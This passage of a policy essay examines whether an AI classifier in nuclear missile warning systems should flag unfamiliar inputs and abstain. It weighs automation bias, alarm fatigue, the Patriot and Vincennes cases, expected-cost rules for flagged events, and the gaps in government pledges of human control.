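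The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still under testing. The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' behavior as a sign of better-calibrated trust. However, the experiment set whether the advice was correct separately from how the adviser was described, so the description could not help participants tell which advice was right. Listening to stated confidence, such as that in NORAD's reports, helps only if the confidence is calibrated.

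Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, and they took the test three years later. Adjusting for practice scores reduces the problem of unequal starting skill but doesn't remove every difference between the groups. The stakes were also very low, since cadets who finished the survey earned bonus points worth 0.1% of a course.

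No participant in the experiment saw the machine decline to answer. In the rounds without advice, participants were told that their team could not reach them, and they had no chance to reconsider. The experiment therefore did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a machine gave no alert. These are the errors to expect when a filter removes a real missile's track from the screen.

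### Too many alarms and too little practice

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less carefully to alarms after many false ones. Staff at American command posts had many opportunities to develop it. The routine missile display conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted averaged about four a day in 1979 and 12 a day in the first half of 1980. None concerned an actual attack.

Officials worried that false alarms would lead people to take real warnings less seriously. After the false alarm of November 1979, Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that he was disturbed by a "complacency" about handling false alerts, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one to be ignored. No public data seem to show whether the crews actually became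 less careful.

An out-of-distribution detector could make the problem worse, because almost all its flags would be needless. An operator who dismissed every flag without looking would be right more than 99% of the time. Daily experience would therefore encourage operators to ignore flags, which is the most dangerous response when an unfamiliar missile appears.

People make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies, according to a review cited by Kahn and colleagues. If a classifier is nearly always right when it answers, operators may stop checking its answers, and they will have less practice at judging for themselves when it abstains.

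The wildlife system shows how much practice people could lose. Bondi and colleagues estimate that it would cut the pictures people must review from 109,000 to about 1,000 a month, and the work from 302 hours to at most three. Nearly all the remaining pictures would be hard ones, so people would rarely see the ordinary scenes that teach them what an empty landscape looks like. The False Track Reduction filter would have a milder effect, because it would still leave operators with dozens of false tracks a day.

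The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports similar worries from a workshop of 30 nuclear and AI specialists. Participants feared that operators who relied on AI would lose skill and critical judgement, and might panic if the system failed. They were less concerned about outputs that people could check without time pressure. These are expert opinions rather than measurements, and the participants called for more psychological research on how people react to different ways of presenting information.

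A center could keep its operators in practice by mixing ordinary tracks and simulated strange ones into their work. Because it would know the right answers, it could measure how often operators judged cases correctly when the machine abstained. But running simulated attacks on live equipment caused the errors of 5 and 6 March 1980, and probably the alarm of November 1979. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before that alarm but had not received the money. It opened an off-site test facility in September 1980. Separate equipment is safer, although operators may behave differently if they know they are in an exercise.

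Hart and Goldwater doubted that any checklist could cover every scenario, but a checklist for abstentions would not have to predict their causes. It could have the operator inspect the raw track, ask about tests in progress, consult a sensor that bypasses the classifier, and report a confidence level by a fixed deadline. It would also need a rule for what happens if the operator still can't decide by then, because a real missile would still be approaching.

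### Hospitals, air defence and earthquakes

Medicine has the most developed research on deferral. CoDoC, which Google researchers and their partners described in 2023, learns from past cases when to accept an AI's reading of a medical image and when to pass it to a clinician. On British breast-screening data, it reduced false positives by 25% compared with the usual double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. But the test used readings that clinicians had already made without knowing about any deferral. The wildlife experiment suggests that clinicians might perform differently if they received only the deferred cases, with a message from the AI.

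A crew under time pressure can accept a wrong label from its machine. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a descending British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they shot down the jet, killing both people aboard. The jet's identification signal did not work, and the battery did not have all of its own communications equipment. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

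A British inquiry concluded that the Tornado would probably have been classified differently if the Patriot crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. A little more tracking also resolved the doubt in March 1980, when a Soviet missile exercise led to a threat assessment conference. The conference ended after five minutes, when officers determined that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The Patriot crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, so a message that the classification was doubtful might have helped only if they had also been trained to wait.

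Giving people the final decision does not guarantee a better one, because people can also reject correct information. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, replaced that identification with their own wrong judgement.

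Earthquake warning leaves even less time. ShakeAlert, the automated system for the American West Coast, can give people only seconds before the shaking arrives. In December 2025 it reportedly sent a warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that had not happened, and the US Geological Survey cancelled it. A human check would have prevented this false warning but would also delay most real ones until they were useless. When a missed event does far more harm than a false alarm, a rule that weighs those harms favours abstaining only if it does less harm than a false alarm. For a system that tells people to take cover under a table, abstaining usually does more harm.

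| System | What it shares with nuclear warning | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CoDoC | Rare dangerous cases among many harmless ones, and a person who receives the doubtful ones | An enemy, a deadline of minutes, and a shortage of confirmed past cases |
| Patriot | Automated labels, possible deception, little time and a risk of losing the second source | Consequences on the scale of a nuclear war |
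| ShakeAlert | Many sensors feeding shared software, and a warning that quickly loses its value | An enemy, and a response that could itself cause a catastrophe |

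## The argument for the safeguard, premise by premise

The case for giving a missile warning system an out-of-distribution detector and the option to abstain depends on five claims:

1. Dangerous false alarms tend to be unfamiliar to the classifier.
2. A detector will flag them.
3. The flag arrives in time, and people understand it.
4. Acting on a flag is safer than acting on a label that the classifier was forced to give.
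5. The safeguard does not suppress warning of a real attack.

The safeguard can help with a false alarm only if the first three claims all hold for it, so their success rates multiply. Suppose 70% of dangerous false alarms are unfamiliar and people understand 70% of flags in time. A detector with an AUROC of 0.90, at the usual threshold, catches about 57% of unfamiliar inputs. The safeguard would then help with 0.7 × 0.57 × 0.7, or about 28%, of dangerous false alarms. That would be well worth having if the safeguard did no harm elsewhere, which the last two claims address.

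### Are dangerous false alarms unfamiliar?

Warning crews dismiss common kinds of false track every day, so an alarm that goes far up the chain has probably got past people who know the usual causes. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses American records from 1977 to 1983, which show that few alarms get that far. NORAD held between 43 and 255 conferences a year about possible attacks, 999 in all. This count is much narrower than the one in the Senate investigation, which included thousands of routine conferences. In the same seven years there were six threat assessment conferences, the next level up, or about one for every 170 conferences about possible attacks.

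But a false alarm can also escalate because it is convincing, and the more closely it resembles an attack, the more dangerous it is. An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that do not resemble its training data. If those data include simulated attacks, the most convincing false alarms will be among the inputs it is least likely to flag. The exercise data that caused the false alarm of November 1979 are an example.

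A defender of the safeguard can reply that the resemblance is seldom complete. The moon returned echoes at a plausible distance but moved at the wrong speed, and in 1979 the sensors had detected nothing that matched the display. A detector that receives data from several stages of the system has more chances to find such a mismatch. The claim is therefore plausible for natural events and faulty equipment, but much weaker for real launches whose purpose is unclear, such as the Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

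### Will a detector flag them?

Detectors miss many out-of-distribution inputs that resemble the training data, and convincing false alarms are likely to be among them. The 57% figure may therefore be too high for the alarms that matter most. Crews may also come to treat the absence of a flag as confirmation that an alarm is real. A detector might have mistaken the sunlight that caused the 1983 false alarm for an ordinary launch, and an officer who saw no flag could then have trusted the alarm more.

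The best reply is that a general detector only has to supplement the specific detectors that developers can build for faults they can name. It can be useful without catching most of the remaining false alarms, provided that the procedures don't treat an alarm as more credible because the detector didn't flag it.

### Does the flag arrive in time?

Software can calculate a flag in a fraction of a second. People then need time to read it and find out what it means, and Barrett and colleagues' model offers a way to weigh that time against the benefit. They assume that the time needed to recognise an alarm as false varies around an average *y*, following an exponential distribution. If leaders have *w* minutes before they must decide, the chance that a false alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is

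exp(−*w*/*y*).

If *y* is five minutes, the chance is 1.8% with 20 minutes available, 13.5% with ten and 37% with five.

Suppose a flag shows the crew where to look, cutting the average time to resolve an alarm from five minutes to four, but reading and discussing the flag first takes one minute. With ten minutes available, the chance of an unresolved alarm falls from 13.5% to 10.5%. With five minutes it stays at 37%, and with three it rises from 55% to 61%. In this example the flag helps only if more than five minutes remain. Barrett and colleagues put the decision time at up to half an hour for a land-based missile and effectively zero for some submarine-launched ones, so whether the flag helps or distracts the crew could depend on the attack.

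Procedures can reduce the minute lost, because crews have less to discuss if they have agreed beforehand which sensor to consult and who reports the result. Crews also have to remember that an abstention is not an all-clear.

### Is a flag safer than a forced label?

A classifier that must label every track can assign nearly 100% confidence to its label for an unfamiliar one. Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, warns of this kind of problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, arguing that AI across the many systems that inform leaders may create false confidence in what they are told. Flagging the track as out-of-distribution would at least show that the classifier's confidence score deserves little trust.

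However, nobody launches missiles because of a classifier's label alone, so labels and flags should be compared by the actions they lead to. The label "false" leads to no action, and it would nearly always be right because almost all unfamiliar events are harmless. A flag may lead to a conference, which can itself set military forces in motion, as it did in June 1980.

However, the rare events that are labelled wrongly could include the first launch of a new missile, and Chow's rule favours abstaining when a possible error would do enough harm and abstaining would do little. Abstaining does little harm if a flag only makes an operator look again. One panelist at a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) also argued that responding slowly to a possible nuclear escalation can calm a crisis by leaving time for diplomacy.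 Whether a flag is safer than a label therefore depends on what people do with flagged events and how much time they lose.

### The real attack as an unfamiliar input

Nobody has carried out a large nuclear missile attack, so a classifier's training data can include only test launches, smaller attacks with conventional missiles, and simulations. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, says this "thankful" lack of data makes such systems harder to train well. The lack of data also casts doubt on the claim that the safeguard will not suppress a real warning, because a detector that works properly may flag a real attack as out-of-distribution.

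Whether an out-of-distribution detector would accept a real attack as familiar depends on the features it receives. A known missile burns in much the same way in an attack as in a test, so a detector that receives only brightness and burn time would probably accept each track. But in an attack, many missiles would rise at once, from operational bases instead of test sites, and head for another country. A detector that received their number, position and heading would very likely flag them as unfamiliar. Training the detector on simulated attacks might prevent this, but it would then also accept exercise data that leaked into the warning system.

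Bayes' theorem shows what a flag is worth as evidence. It multiplies the odds of an attack by

*P*(flag | attack) / *P*(flag | false alarm).

Suppose a detector flags 90% of real attacks and 60% of serious false alarms. A flag then multiplies the odds of an attack by 1.5, making one slightly more likely, so a crew would be wrong to find the flag reassuring. If training on simulated attacks lowered the share of real attacks flagged to 10%, a flag would divide the odds by six and give the crew reason to doubt that the attack was real. But the 10% would hold only if the simulations resembled the actual attack, and nobody can measure that beforehand.

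The safeguard can avoid much of this difficulty when it works alongside a filter such as False Track Reduction, where it is enough to bar the filter from removing flagged tracks. By the published figures, an 80% reduction would remove about 5,200 of 6,500 false tracks a month. If a detector flagged 5% of those removed, operators would get 260 back each month. They would then examine roughly 52 false tracks a day, compared with 43 with the filter alone and 217 with no filter. In this role the detector makes a missed attack less likely because it protects a real missile's track from deletion.

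That rule only brings the track to a person's attention. The crews and commanders who assess it still have to decide what the flag implies about an attack.

### Three rules for a flagged event

One option is to treat every flagged event as no attack. This rule is attractive because it would have given the right answer in all the famous false alarms, but those cases don't show how it would perform in a real attack. The rule would also give an enemy an obvious strategy of making an attack look unfamiliar.

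They could instead treat every flagged event as an attack. That would be absurd with 11 needless flags a day, and even if the detector raised only one flag a year, the rule could start a war over a research rocket.

The remaining choice is to seek more evidence, which requires a source that can settle the question and enough time to use it. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *M* the cost of a missed attack and *F* the cost of launching in response to a false alarm. Suppose the further check misses a share *b* of real attacks and wrongly confirms a share *a* of harmless events. Waiting for the result also forfeits a share *d* of what a prompt response would have saved. The expected cost of seeking evidence is then

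*p*(*b* + *d*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*aF*.

The table compares the rules when *M* and *F* are both 1,000,000, *b* is 2% and *a* is 1 in 10,000. The first column of results might correspond to an uneasy period, and the second to a moment when other evidence already points to an attack.

| Rule for a flagged event | Expected cost if the probability of attack is 0.1% | Expected cost if it is 60% |
|---|---|---|
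| Treat as no attack | 1,000 | 600,000 |
| Treat as an attack | 999,000 | 400,000 |
| Seek evidence, when waiting forfeits 5% | 170 | 42,040 |
| Seek evidence, when waiting forfeits 90% | 1,020 | 552,040 |

If waiting forfeits 5%, seeking evidence leads to by far the smallest loss in both situations. If waiting forfeits 90%, seeking evidence is slightly worse than dismissing the event in the first situation, and treating the event as an attack leads to the smallest loss in the second.

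### How posture sets the cost of waiting

How much of its ability to retaliate a country loses by waiting depends mainly on whether its forces can survive a first strike. Submarines hidden at sea can retaliate hours or days later, so a country that relies on them and is prepared to absorb a strike loses little if the system abstains while the warning is checked. A country that relies on missiles in known silos, and plans to launch them on warning before the incoming warheads arrive, could lose most of its ability to respond during the same delay.

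AI outside the warning system could change this. Shanahan argues that if an adversary's AI could reliably find a country's submarines and mobile launchers, the country might stop trusting them to survive an attack. The country would then find it harder to respond patiently to a flag from its warning system, even though the detector had not changed.

Some countries might try to protect retaliation by automating it. In a background paper for the Federation's roundtable, Austin Long of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describes Perimetr, a semi-automated Soviet system. Once leaders activated it and certain conditions were met, it would enable a launch without further decision from them. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) calls such "dead hand" systems highly controversial. A leader who trusted one could wait for better evidence, because retaliation would no longer depend on the leader's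 survival. But the system would need its own way of detecting that an attack had happened, and an attack would be unfamiliar to it too.

The table sets the loss from launching on a false alarm (*F*) equal to the loss from missing a real attack (*M*), which is also open to dispute. Launching missiles does not stop the ones already on their way, so a prompt response saves only things like bombers, silo-based missiles and leaders' lives. A launch in response to a false alarm starts a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. If *F* is ten times *M*, treating the event as an attack at a probability of 60% has an expected loss of 4,000,000, and seeking evidence has the lowest expected loss even when waiting forfeits 90% of what a prompt response would save.

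Supporters of a prompt response can answer that its main purpose is to deter an attack. According to *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018), people believe high alert makes a deliberate attack less likely, but it also makes an accidental launch more likely. The best level of alert depends on the size of each effect, and neither size is well known.

### A burst of flags during a crisis

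At 11 flags a day, a center would receive one about every two hours. Twenty in an hour could hardly be a coincidence, so the crew would look for a common cause. A faulty sensor or a software update could make many readings unfamiliar at once. So could an enemy jamming the satellites or breaking into the network that carries their data. An enemy might do either just before an attack.

The two explanations call for opposite responses. An officer who suspects a fault will discount the warnings until technicians repair it, while one who suspects interference may see it as the start of an attack. In peacetime a fault is the better guess, since NORAD used to have two or three computer or communications faults a year and has never faced a nuclear attack. In a crisis an attack on the sensors becomes more plausible, but a fault is no less likely.

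The detector can't distinguish a fault from enemy interference, because it reports only that the readings are strange. Other information might help. Flags that all come from one satellite, or that began minutes after a software update, suggest a fault. Flags from satellites and radars that share no software are harder to explain as a fault. But an enemy could make interference look like a fault by disabling a single satellite or by timing the interference to coincide with maintenance. A center would do better to keep equipment diagnostics on a separate channel from the data that the detector examines, so that one intrusion could not easily corrupt both.

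An unresolved alarm is also more dangerous during a crisis. Barrett and colleagues assume that in calm times the United States and Russia would launch only if both infrared satellites and radar reported an attack, but that in a crisis either would be enough. They also assume that in a crisis a single low-level alarm can reach the president if nobody resolves it before the decision time runs out. An abstention that delays resolving an alarm could cause this.

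At the average American rate for 1977 to 1983, about eight low-level alarms would occur in each country during a three-week crisis. If alarms take an average of five minutes to resolve and leaders have 20 minutes to decide, the chance that at least one alarm in a given country remains unresolved when that time runs out is about 14%. If leaders have ten minutes, the chance is about 67%. The five-minute average is invented, so the difference between the two percentages matters more than their exact values.

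### Estimates of war from a false alarm

How much the safeguard could achieve also depends on how likely a false alarm is to start a nuclear war in the first place. Barrett and colleagues provide the most detailed public estimate. They list the combinations of events that could lead to a mistaken American or Russian launch in a fault tree, a diagram that links each failure to the conditions it needs. The rate of mistaken launches is

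*x* = Σᵢ *x*ᵢ × (product of the conditions' probabilities),

where *x*ᵢ is the yearly rate of one kind of alarm. The conditions include a conference passing the alarm to the president and the president deciding to launch. The chance of at least one mistaken launch in *t* years is 1 − exp(−*xt*).

Many of these inputs are guesses with wide ranges. Barrett and colleagues put the yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis between zero and 6%, with 2% the most likely value, based on one such crisis, the Cuban missile crisis, in 50 years. They assume that a crisis lasts 13 to 30 days, that false alarms still occur at the rates of 1977 to 1983, and that Russian procedures work roughly like American ones. In an appendix, they note that there is little public data on how often alarms occur in either country.

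No president has ever launched missiles because of a false alarm, so the paper has to estimate the probability of such a launch from a record of zeros. It starts by treating every probability as equally plausible, then updates on the record. After *n* alarms without a launch, the average estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 3% after 30 alarms and 17% after four. The paper accepts that such methods probably make some of the inputs too high, but adds that the model leaves out many ways in which a war could start.

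The model was run 10,000 times with different input values. In one version, leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, while in the other they would do so only during a crisis.

| Yearly chance of a mistaken launch | Leaders might believe an alarm at any time | Only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| Range containing 90% of results | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
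| Median if both countries keep missile submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both countries lower their alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The top of the range is hard to reconcile with history. If the chance of a mistaken launch had been 7% every year since 1975, the world would have had only about a 2.5% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At the median of 0.9% a year, it would have had a 63% chance, so the lack of a mistaken launch so far is little help in choosing between the median and lower figures.

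A safeguard that helped with 28% of dangerous false alarms could lower the risk by at most about 28%, if it added no new dangers. Moving the submarines would cut the median risk estimate by two thirds or more, because it gives leaders more time to resolve an alarm, whatever its cause. It would also reduce the downsides of abstention. These comparisons are more useful than the percentages, and Barrett and colleagues also advise giving more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values.

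Later researchers have been more cautious or have asked broader questions. Barrett notes in a report for RAND that the United States appears to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Baum and colleagues set out 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and collected 60 historical incidents, but declined to give a probability because it would take "considerable guesswork". Experts disagree about how close the past incidents came to war. Baum and colleagues cite one study arguing that many came quite close and another arguing that none has since 1945.

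In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a team from the prediction platform Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, and considered an accident or a response to a false alarm the most likely route to nuclear escalation. Open Nuclear Network (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%, or about 0.24% and 0.05% a year.

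Those figures cover every cause, yet both are below Barrett and colleagues' main median for false alarms alone. The two estimates aren't quite comparable, since a mistaken launch might kill fewer than ten million people. But the gap suggests that the model's figures are too high or the forecasters' are too low, and there is no good way to tell which. The forecasters' record of accuracy comes mostly from questions settled within six months.

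### What the military measures

The American military does measure the reliability of another part of the nuclear system, the one that carries out launch orders. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 Strategic Command instruction that the Nautilus Institute, a research group Hayes directs, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The instruction requires the armed services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and complete every step needed to carry it out. It also rates the radio link through which aircraft can command land-based missiles as fully satisfactory if it works 99% of the time and unacceptable below 96%.

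These tests begin with a valid order, so they do not measure the chance that the warning behind it was wrong. That is unsurprising, since the instruction covers weapons and warning systems have their own certification, whose rules are secret. But the military has a public standard for carrying out a launch order and no comparable public standard for how often crews correctly resolve a doubtful warning before the deadline.

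Hayes argues that confident figures for the first part could make commanders, and especially a president, more inclined to use nuclear weapons. He also thinks the instruction's measures are too narrow for systems that include AI and should cover false positives, false negatives and the time people take to work with the software. A center that used abstention could also measure the share of flagged events that its crews judge correctly in time, but only on past events and simulations.

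### What a pledge of human control leaves open

Some experts support using AI to detect attacks but oppose using it in launch decisions. Long argues that AI could assess a possible attack faster by combining sensor data with records of earlier launches. He considers the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with that of the present system, which is already largely automated. *Out of the Loop Again* notes that AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* suggests that better processing could give leaders more time if the military tests the software with operators who are tired or under pressure.

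These arguments are strongest for events that resemble past launches, which a mass attack or a new weapon might not.

Other experts accept human control of the launch decision but doubt that it is enough. In *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) report concerns that keeping a human in the loop "may be a necessary but insufficient approach". AI and other technologies can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. Shanahan takes a similar view and wants leaders to know what part AI played in the intelligence they receive. He also writes that there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its command systems. The Federation's memo reports that simpler forms of AI are already used in early-warning sensors, so the disagreement may partly be about what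 counts as AI or as direct use.

Governments have mostly made promises about the launch decision. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, reviewed in July 2026, lists statements in favour of human control from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The statements differ in scope. The American government repeated in May 2026 that a human would stay in the loop for both informing and executing the president's decisions, but a law Congress passed for fiscal year 2025 requires human action only in executing them. India's statement covers decisions about nuclear weapons. Russia has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

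The association reports that states have not agreed on definitions or guidelines for using AI in nuclear operations and are not actively discussing how to enforce the principle. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" concerns a weapon that needs an operator to select and authorise its targets. A detector does not select targets, so a warning system could use any abstention rule and still satisfy that definition.

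Two warning centers could both keep the pledge and still treat the same flagged track differently. One might tell the president that there is no confirmed attack and continue to watch. The other might report a possible attack by an unknown type of missile and begin a conference. In both cases only the president could order a launch, but the two presidents would have different information. The pledge does not specify who receives a flagged event, how long that person has, who may change the detector's threshold, or what the center should report if time runs out before anyone identifies the track.
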